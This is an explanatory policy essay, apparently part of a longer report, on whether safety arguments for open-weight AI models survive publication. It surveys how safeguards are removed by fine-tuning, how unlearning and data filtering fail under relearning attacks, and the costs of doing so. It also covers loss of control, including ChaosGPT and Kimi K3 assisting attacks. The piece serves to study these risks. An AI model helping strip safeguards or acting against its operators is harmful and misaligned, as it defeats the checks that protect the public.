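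The software's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since he released it in 2025, and that these have been downloaded 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, but even at one person for every thirty downloads, as assumed earlier for gpt-oss, more than 400,000 people would have a copy of one. In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. He searched by model name, so his count probably includes some duplicates and misses models with less obvious names.

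After ten minutes of safeguard removal on ordinary hardware, Llama 3.3 answered questions about poisons that it had previously refused. That is far too little time to teach a model toxicology, so the information must have been in the weights when Meta published them. A refusal therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that removing safeguards greatly increased compliance but barely changed knowledge.

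However, the newspaper reported that the models responded, not that their answers were correct or would have helped anyone cause harm. Some of the information is also easy to find without a model. The tests are good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but much weaker evidence that these models are dangerous without them.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning it withstands. Each step updates the weights once on a small batch of examples. Tamper-resistant training tries to raise this number. In one method, TAR, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

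Researchers have often claimed that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Casper's estimate is lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that people can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples.

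One likely reason for the gap is that researchers testing their own defence try only a few attacks, with settings that may not suit the attacker. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, running 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and tampering. They kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request without giving useful answers. They then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

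Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special defences, including TAR. The team used the weights released by the inventors of those defences, so poor reimplementation can't explain the failures. But the benchmark mainly measures whether a model still refuses, so it doesn't show how hard it is to restore knowledge that a model lacks.

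### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. RMU, a 2024 method that researchers still use for comparison, pushes the model's internal representations of text on that subject towards a random direction, while leaving its representations of other text roughly unchanged. The model then does badly on questions about the subject.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Ten such examples can't teach a model a hazardous subject, so RMU must have left most of the knowledge in place. The researchers concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge.

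Newer methods include the attacker in the training objective. In one that the survey describes, the developer looks for weights w that minimise

[max F(w + δ) over all changes δ of size at most ρ] + λR(w)

Here F measures how much of the unwanted knowledge the model shows, R is its error on everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two. δ is the change an attacker's fine-tuning makes to the weights. If the developer makes the first term small, the model still shows little of the unwanted knowledge after any change up to size ρ. But an attacker who trains for longer can make a larger change, and the developer can't prevent this once the weights are published.

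*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that better resists retraining, but warns against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. It tests only retraining, not other attacks such as prompts designed to get around the unlearning. It recommends combining unlearning with access controls and monitoring, which a developer can't impose on people who have downloaded the weights.

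### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never learned a subject. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about potentially dangerous biology. They measured the effect with questions on "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

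The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a smaller, more specialised set used in the final phase. The weaker version filtered the main data the same way, but applied the classifier to the final set and removed only about 5% of it. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models were not trained on less data.

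A model could score 46% on WMDP-Bio, the standard test of this knowledge, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them.

On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

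The advantage of filtering was clearer when the team attacked the models. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, more than ten times as much as models with circuit breaking withstood, with or without further adversarial training. Fine-tuning on harmless text can uncover hidden knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge that the model never had. When the team fine-tuned on harmless encyclopedia text, circuit breaking failed quickly, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

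Still, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these attacks took about 10 processor-hours, or $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

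That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training text, which may be the more expensive part. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, though they say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result.

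As with removing refusals, only one holder of the weights has to restore the filtered knowledge and republish the model. But people who remove refusals often just find them annoying, whereas someone who spends months teaching a model about biological weapons probably has a more specific purpose. Filtering may therefore reduce the number of altered versions by more than the extra work alone would.

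### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A holder can also put the missing information in the prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

In the earlier notation, C(w, a) includes answering these questions when a includes the right documents, but not when a is only a chat window. The developer removed the knowledge from w, but anyone with the weights can put it back through a, for example by connecting a search engine. Filtering therefore supports a narrower inability claim than it seems to, namely that the model can't supply the knowledge from its own weights, up to some amount of hostile training. That claim doesn't cover whether the model can help someone who has the documents. If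 the developer's answer is that nobody will give the model the documents, that is an opportunity claim.

A developer might reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person can find it without the model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point themselves, which is a version of the earlier test of whether a set-up would succeed without the model. The reply is good when the hard part is finding a fact, but less convincing when the hard part is understanding a technical paper or combining several, since a model might do that for someone who could not.

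The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would plan a long procedure from a collection of papers. The team designed the questions to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract, so a model could answer them by reading carefully. Planning a long procedure is harder and might depend much more on background knowledge that the filter removed.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models mostly stopped them from using the abstracts. But every defence, including this one, failed against an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstracts, which anyone with the weights can carry out.

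O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could use this limit by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users but not others. This works only while the company controls what the model can read.

### How well the result has held up

Later studies agree that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but disagree about how much longer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, training models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

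An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to recover the unfiltered model's performance on medical text with the best kind of token filtering as with RMU. With document filtering, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as with RMU. The two studies used different subjects, measures and comparison methods, but the document-filtering result is a reason not to treat a tenfold advantage as typical.

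In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, and every 50 training steps they also used some of those documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting them. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this multiplied the fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguard by 20, though the amount was still small. The model lost little general ability but more of its ability in biology, a related subject.

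Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that process protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. The researchers then retrained the models on the missing sequences, and even the largest model recovered fully for $47 to $79 of computing time. Because the sequences are public, an attacker would avoid most of the cost of assembling data.

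| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to threats | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medicine | Undone after 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | Undone after 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Undone within 1.4 billion tokens, for under $80 |

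The rows are not directly comparable, since protein data is not text. Much of the gap between the first two rows probably arises because O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers. A model may get better at predicting that text by picking up style and vocabulary before it has learned many facts.

It is also unclear how the effects of filtering change in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering opens a wider initial gap as models grow, as did Maiwald and colleagues, but in the models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the gap from filtering alone stayed about the same on medical questions. Rathi and Radford also found that the fine-tuning needed for recovery, as a share of original training, fell as models grew, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. The largest models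 in these studies are far smaller than the leading open-weight models, so either trend might matter a lot.

Commercial releases don't show whether filtering training data keeps dangerous capabilities out of published weights, because developers publish little about their filters. The UK AI Security Institute notes that outsiders don't know the details of the filtering methods, how developers evaluate them or how well they work. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for gpt-oss, yet a version that its researchers fine-tuned and gave a browser did about as well as o3 on external biology tests. Without an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss for comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the filter made.

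Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor at the University of Chicago, raised a different objection in The Irish Times, arguing that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to detect malicious use. Rathi and Radford tested a similar concern by training filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

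So the objection depends on the kind of filter. Even the better filter left the models worse at telling one medical field from another, which could be a problem for a developer who wants a model to discuss most of a subject but refuse one part of it. The objection matters most for users who mean no harm, since a hostile user with the weights can remove the refusals anyway.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

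O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It seems to work much less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained without toxic text and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

Hacking fits the first description only in part. Some of it is specialised knowledge, such as details of particular flaws, but much of it is ordinary programming. To stop the coding model from writing the rainfall program, a developer would have to remove documents about loops, files and network requests, which would make the model useless for most other programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes AI systems' particular skill at finding flaws in public code to the large datasets available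 for training. A model that can read code well enough to fix a bug can probably also recognise some bugs that an attacker could use.

Some developers filter cybersecurity material out of their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing exploit collections, malware source code and material on attackers' methods. To check whether the model could hack despite the filtering, the developer tested it on 50 challenges from the security company Irregular. Forty tested individual skills, and ten required long sequences of steps.

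*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) gives some evidence that a lack of written know-how is not the main constraint. It tested AI agents on 15 security challenges, three times each, with and without documents explaining how to approach such tasks. Without the documents, the agents succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. The fullest set of documents raised this by 8.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from a 6.8-point loss to a 24.6-point gain. OpenAI similarly found that extra training on hacking challenges added little to gpt-oss, whose failures came mostly from poor time management and misuse of tools.

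This evidence is indirect. The agents had presumably learned about security during training, so extra documents may have added little to what they knew. A model trained without any such material might gain more from the documents, or might do worse from the start. An experiment like *Deep Ignorance*, but for hacking, would be a much better test. It would compare versions of the same model trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

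Replacing the missing data may also be easier for hacking than for biology. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a seven-person team that improved the coding and security skills of open-weight models through further training. Other models produced much of the training data by attempting tasks in software environments, and the team kept about 164,000 checked records of these attempts. A computer can often test whether a program works, whereas checking a biological procedure may require a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues expect the expense of good data to slow attackers in biology, but it is therefore probably a smaller obstacle in hacking.

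Filtering could still weaken a model's more specialised security skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that good security training data is hard to obtain and that agents still make limited use of specialist security tools. But the paper argues for developing these skills, because defenders need them to find weaknesses before attackers do. To keep attackers from using the most advanced abilities, it suggests giving only authorised users access to them. A developer can enforce that restriction on its own servers but not on published weights.

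## Which other arguments for safety survive publication?

Testing and filtering can support an inability claim, but usually only for certain subjects and a stated amount of retraining. Developers who publish weights therefore often give other reasons for thinking a release is safe. They may argue that few people can afford to run the model, that its likely targets are well defended, or that it adds little to what other models already make possible.

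Some opportunity claims survive publication, as inability claims do. In the earlier notation, publication widens the relevant affordances from P, which the developer permits, to A, which any holder could obtain. But A has limits. A holder may lack the money for processors, a supplier may refuse an order for DNA, and a company may already have fixed the flaw a hacker hoped to exploit. An argument based on these limits is still an opportunity claim, but people other than the developer enforce the limits.

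### What it costs to run the largest models

The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a holder would need at least 13 and would probably rent two machines with eight each. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, this costs $32 an hour, or about $5,400 a week. Compressing each parameter to half a byte usually reduces accuracy a little and would let the model fit on one machine, for half the price. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about five machines at one byte per parameter, or $80 an hour.

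Retraining a model costs more than running it. Changing every weight takes several times as much memory, because the processors also have to store how each weight should change. Common methods avoid most of this extra memory use by training a small set of added weights instead. At about $2 per processor-hour, a team that used 64 processors for a week would pay about $21,500, plus the cost of failed attempts. Finding people who can do the work is probably harder than paying for the processors.

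These sums exclude people with no budget, but not a criminal group or a government. Many users also don't need to rent a machine, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives prices for attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither open-weight model completed the whole attack, so their prices are for incomplete attempts.

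How much protection hardware costs provide depends on the harm. Someone who wants advice on one dangerous procedure might use a million tokens, which would cost about 46 cents at the GLM-5.2 rate. Someone who wants to attack thousands of companies at once has to pay for thousands of runs, and $10,000 would buy about 217 runs of GLM-5.2 or 8,400 of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware costs therefore limit the scale of misuse much more than whether it happens, so they offer little reassurance to a developer worried about a single catastrophe.

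Hardware requirements can outlast the skill barrier. When a skilled team strips a model's safeguards and republishes it, other users no longer need that skill, but they still need hardware that can run a 1,000-gigabyte model. The hardware barrier disappears only if someone also hosts the altered version for others or trains a smaller model to imitate it. It also weakens as processors get cheaper, while the weights stay available.

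### Hosts, cloud companies and export controls

Kapoor and colleagues list three places where people run open-weight models. Dedicated hosts, such as Together and Amazon Bedrock, know which models their customers are using, so a developer could ask them to monitor or filter requests. General cloud companies rent out processors and may not know what runs on them. When people use their own hardware, nobody else can see what they do.

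Checks by dedicated hosts could reach many people. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large platform that routes requests to different models, in mid-2026. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But a customer turned away by one host can try another, and then run the model on a rented machine.

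Cloud companies could close some of that gap by identifying customers who rent enough processors to run or retrain a very large model. The US government proposed such rules for foreign customers but never adopted them. Even strict rules would work best against unusually large orders. An order for two machines looks like ordinary business use, and a check at that level would also catch universities and small companies.

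Export controls work well on hosted models, as the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, because one company can switch the model off. They work less well on open-weight models, whose files anyone can copy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks they can still help after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". Processors are an obvious candidate because people can't copy them. An effective limit on exports of advanced processors could stop a foreign group from running thousands of copies of a model, though probably not from running one.

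The United States has mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on some closed weights, but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The exclusion has a practical reason. Just Security, which publishes analysis of national security law, points out that controls on open models would force developers to check each customer's identity, which would end open access and do little about misuse within the country.

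A government can also pressure hosts. In September 2026, Lawfare described reports that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot AI and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would probably quickly reduce ordinary use of these models in the United States, since large hosts have a lot to lose. It would have little effect on someone who already has the weights and doesn't intend to obey the law.

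The same is true of licences, which mainly constrain companies that lawyers can find.

None of these measures stops a determined, well-funded holder. Prices, checks and licences make misuse harder or more expensive, which may reduce the number of people who try it. That reduction matters for common harms like fraud, but a safety case for a catastrophe has to cover the people who still try.

### Defences at the target

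Some harms require more than a capable model. A hacker needs a flaw that the target hasn't fixed, and someone trying to make a dangerous virus needs materials that a supplier may refuse to sell. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these obstacles. Tse and colleagues include them under "societal resilience" (a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm), one of the four dimensions of their framework. They conclude that the same model could be above the threshold for release in one society and below it in a more resilient one.

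#### How long defenders have

Software defences depend mostly on having time to fix flaws. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could fix their systems first. If open-weight models reach the same level some months later, many of those flaws should already be fixed.

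AISI measured how long this takes. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks. The gap in AISI's 2025 tests was 6 to 10 months. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their scores.

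Other estimates are similar, ranging from three to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an earlier estimate. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

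Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier can differ even for the same model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, whereas AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to a model released five months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of four to eight months seems reasonable for 2026.

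The average gap between open and closed models may not predict how long defenders have after a sudden jump in capability. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than earlier closed models. The British and US institutes later tested Kimi K3 on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did much worse than the leading US models but better than GLM-5.2. It also helped with attacks, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it.

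Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model finds a flaw in 100,000 computers, and that owners fix half of the computers that are still vulnerable every two months. If an open model can exploit the flaw after four months, 25,000 computers are still vulnerable. If it takes seven months, about 8,800 are. If the owners of 10,000 computers never install the fix and the rest are fixed at the same rate, the totals are 32,500 and about 18,000. The extra three months still reduce the number of vulnerable computers, but no delay protects the 10,000 that are never fixed.

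Patching greatly reduces harms that grow with the number of vulnerable computers, such as mass extortion, but it does much less against an attacker who needs only one old machine in a hospital or power station.

#### Defenders with the same model

Supporters of open release often reply that defenders can use the published model too. Tse and colleagues think open weights let organisations run their defences on their own machines and respond faster, without depending on a few companies. Thinking Machines cites the winning team in the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, which fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

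The benefit is largest for defenders who couldn't otherwise get a good model. A bank that already has early access to the best closed model gains little when a weaker one becomes public, while a small charity may gain a lot. But the charity also needs someone to run the model, test its fixes and install them. An attacker can skip most of this work and needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to fix many. Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and attackers gain access to them. Nobody has measured this well enough for a developer to rely on it.

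#### DNA orders

Biology differs because an attacker with information still needs materials. Tse and colleagues suggest mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. They can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and refuse the order or ask questions. Fine-tuning a model or removing its refusals would not change the company's decision.

Screening is still limited by how many suppliers do it. If nine in ten screen carefully, a determined buyer will look for the tenth. Some dangerous organisms also exist in nature, so an attacker might not need to order DNA. And a capable enough model might help the buyer find a gap in the checks, so the defence isn't wholly independent of the model.

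A developer's best argument from DNA screening would name the step that screening blocks, show that every realistic route passes through that step, and give evidence that suppliers enforce the checks. That would be a real reason to think a harm unlikely, even if the model could explain every other step. But the argument would hold only while suppliers keep enforcing the checks, which the developer cannot ensure.

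Other harms have no equivalent barrier. Synthetic images of child abuse, for example, are harmful in themselves. Tse and colleagues add that people who hold a model's weights can remove the watermarks that would help platforms recognise AI-generated content, which weakens one of the few defences against deepfakes and large-scale disinformation.

#### Reacting after the first incident

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, makes a more political argument that governments will probably do little about misuse before the first serious incident and a great deal after it. The post argues that this is tolerable for hacking because early attacks would cost billions of dollars without destroying the internet, and governments would then ban open weights. It expresses more worry about biological attacks, but notes that most non-state attempts have killed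 nobody. It also argues that AI will probably make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, which would give governments a warning.

He acknowledges that attempts may be too rare to provide one. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling the death toll to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts average one every two years, the chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. At five attempts a year, it is under 1%. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

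A ban after the first incident can stop the next release, but people will still have copies of the model used in the incident and of any stronger models published before the ban. The argument works if the models that cause the first incidents are too weak to cause a catastrophe even with later tools, which is an inability claim about those models.

### Marginal risk

Even a dangerous model might change little if people can already get something equally dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Researchers might show that a chatbot explains a dangerous technique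 but not check whether a search engine finds the same explanation.

This criticism was fair, and it explains why some alarming results meant less than they seemed to. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk from automated search for software flaws was low, since people already had experience with earlier tools of that sort. They also expected this assessment to change as models and defences improved, and Mythos Preview suggests that it has changed for hacking.

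Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk when it released Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, because neither was among the most capable models.

#### The argument at its best

Marginal risk is arguably the right measure for a single release decision. If several equally capable models are already public, withholding another protects almost nobody, and people lose any benefits it would have brought.

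The argument also has some force for a model that is better than anything public, if a competitor is about to publish an equal one. In the earlier example, published weights led to about 17 harmful uses over their lifetime. If another developer would publish an equally useful model two months later anyway, misusers would have used that one from then on, so publishing first adds only the harm from those two months, about 1.9 harmful uses.

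But this requires a confident prediction about a competitor. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, both predictions can be correct and the developers can still jointly cause all 17 harmful uses. Neither could have prevented the harm without persuading the other to wait as well.

Comparisons with closed models need more care because hosts restrict and monitor those models. A closed model may already have the same abilities as a new open-weight model, but hostile users may not be able to use them. Tse and colleagues recommend the lightest checks for releases well below the closed frontier. This makes sense if models at that level have proved harmless in practice, but being below the frontier doesn't alone show that a model is harmless, especially once the frontier is dangerous.

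#### How small steps add up

Let R(B) be the risk of misuse when the set of models B is available. The marginal risk of publishing a model m is R(B ∪ {m}) − R(B). If developers publish n models one after another, each marginal risk is measured from the level after the previous release, so the marginal risks add up to the total increase in risk. A rule that each release must add little risk therefore limits the total only if something also limits the number of releases.

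Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 20% over the previous level, and each developer considers this acceptable. After ten releases the chance is 1.2^10, or about 6.2 times the original, and after twenty it is about 38 times, even though every developer could truthfully report a modest increase.

Epoch AI's index shows how gradual the steps can be. The table lists six open-weight models from the index, each scoring higher than the one before.

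| Model | Release | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's score is within the previous model's range of uncertainty, so a developer that compared its new model only with the previous one could reasonably have reported no clear difference. But the total gain over eleven months was 9.4 points, more than the 8.2 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the ranges for the first and last models don't overlap. The index measures general ability rather than danger, and the errors in different models' scores may be related, which would make the comparisons more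 precise than the ranges suggest. But tests of dangerous abilities are often noisier than this index.

The baseline also includes earlier releases that nobody can reverse. If a developer publishes a model by mistake, that model becomes part of the baseline, and later developers can cite it to argue that their own models add little risk. Kimi K3's willingness to help with attacks, for example, would count in favour of publishing the next model that does the same.

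A developer could avoid the drift by always comparing with the models available on a fixed date, such as January 2025. Tse and colleagues suggest instead that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. Under either approach, once the total risk is too high, a developer has to hold back even a model that adds almost nothing to it, although this wouldn't reduce the risk much. Holding the model back makes sense mainly if other developers do the same, so cumulative risk is difficult for a developer to handle alone.

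Low marginal risk also can't show that a model meets an absolute standard, such as the 0.1% threshold of Clymer and colleagues. If existing models already create a 1% chance of a catastrophe, a new model that adds 0.01 percentage points has low marginal risk, but the total risk is 1.01%, which is far from safe.

### Accidents and loss of control

Opportunity claims are hardest to make about misuse, because the person running the model wants to remove the limits. They are easier to make about accidents, because the operator wants the limits to work. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers to summarise patients' notes. The hospital can keep the model off the internet, allow it to read records but not change them, and have staff check the summaries. It can then make an opportunity claim about its own copy, using the same sort of evidence as the developer of a hosted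 model. Once the weights are published, each operator has to make this claim instead of the developer.

The developer can help by publishing monitoring software and recommended permissions, but it can't say how many operators will use them. It also can't repair a flaw for everyone. Tse and colleagues worry that when many applications share a few open base models, one unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of them.

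#### The case that open release makes little difference

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and they say they will add it to their framework if such evidence appears.

Some good arguments for safety still apply after a model's weights are published. Operators have a strong interest in controlling their own systems, and the best-documented recent containment failures happened at the companies that host closed models. Astral Codex Ten argues that even if companies learned to control their models and hobbyists didn't, closed models would still be about six months ahead of open ones. The companies would therefore encounter dangerous behaviour first and have those months to warn others and prepare. Well-behaved closed models would be stronger than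 badly behaved open ones and could help defend against them. Open weights also help researchers outside the companies study misbehaviour.

#### The case that it makes loss of control worse

Critics reply that the head start protects people only if a company notices the dangerous behaviour, recognises it as serious, tells outsiders, and persuades others to act before an open model catches up. If each step has an 80% chance, all four happen only about 41% of the time. Companies have commercial reasons to keep problems quiet, researchers don't agree on what counts as a serious warning, and a few months is very little time to pass and enforce a law. A single developer that ignored the warning and published anyway would undo the restraint of the others.

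The number of operators also matters. Suppose 10,000 organisations run capable agents on published weights, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of one. We should expect about ten such failures a year, even though each organisation is careful. A single company hosting the same model could have a failure rate ten times as high, 1% a year, and still expect only one failure every hundred years. Most of the ten failures might be minor, and one company's failure could affect far more copies at once. But if a single runaway copy could do catastrophic harm, having fewer operators would be much safer.

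Some operators will also want to remove the limits. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It was far too weak to do damage. With a stronger model, the same experiment would combine misuse with loss of control, and the operator could not be relied on to restrain the agent.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tse and colleagues ask what the evidence shows so far, while critics ask what to expect from stronger open-weight agents. Few open-weight agents have been capable enough to produce any evidence, so the lack of it is a weak reason for confidence, though it's a fair reason for a framework to spend its limited attention elsewhere. An argument that operators will control a dangerous model depends on every operator who has a copy. That is decisive for a developer's safety case, which is stronger if it argues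 that the model couldn't do much damage even without controls.

### What the developer can still claim alone

After publication, a developer can show on its own that a model falls well short of a dangerous ability under a stated amount of retraining, with stated tools, until a stated date. It can also measure how the model compares with others on the day of release. It can't maintain any other limit that keeps the model from doing harm, because those limits are maintained by cloud companies, software vendors, DNA suppliers and individual operators, each for their own reasons.

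Publication therefore ends only the opportunity claims that rest on limits the developer enforces. In a safety case, the developer may still use claims that rest on limits other people enforce, as assumptions about the setting. It should say who maintains each limit and give evidence that they do, as Clymer and colleagues ask of any assumption.

These assumptions have to hold for much longer than they would for a hosted model. Suppose a model is safe only while DNA suppliers screen their orders properly, and there is a 5% chance each year that screening breaks down. A host can check the screening every year and withdraw the model if it has broken down. The chance of a breakdown within ten years is about 40%, and a developer who has published the weights could then only ask the suppliers to fix it.

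## How do developers and governments handle the difference?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still rely on limits that other people enforce, but no longer on its own. Few rules state this explicitly. The clearest exception is a framework that Z.AI, which publishes its own models' weights, helped to write. Most other company frameworks imply the same by requiring the company to guard the weights of its most dangerous models. Governments have mostly placed duties on developers, and these duties are much more effective before publication than after it.

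### A lower threshold for open release

Tse and colleagues apply the same list of unacceptable outcomes to hosted and open-weight models but assess the two differently. A company can assess a hosted model as it will run, with refusal training, standing instructions and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend the worst-case assessment and lower threshold described earlier.

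The table applies both rules to four invented models. The danger threshold is 50 points for hosting and 40 for publication.

| Model | Score as hosted | Worst-case score | Host it? | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | 45 | Yes | No |
| C | 5 | 80 | Yes | No |
| D | 55 | 80 | No | No |

Models A, B and C look identical to someone who tests only the hosted versions. Model B would pass if both thresholds were 50, so it fails only because the threshold for publication is lower.

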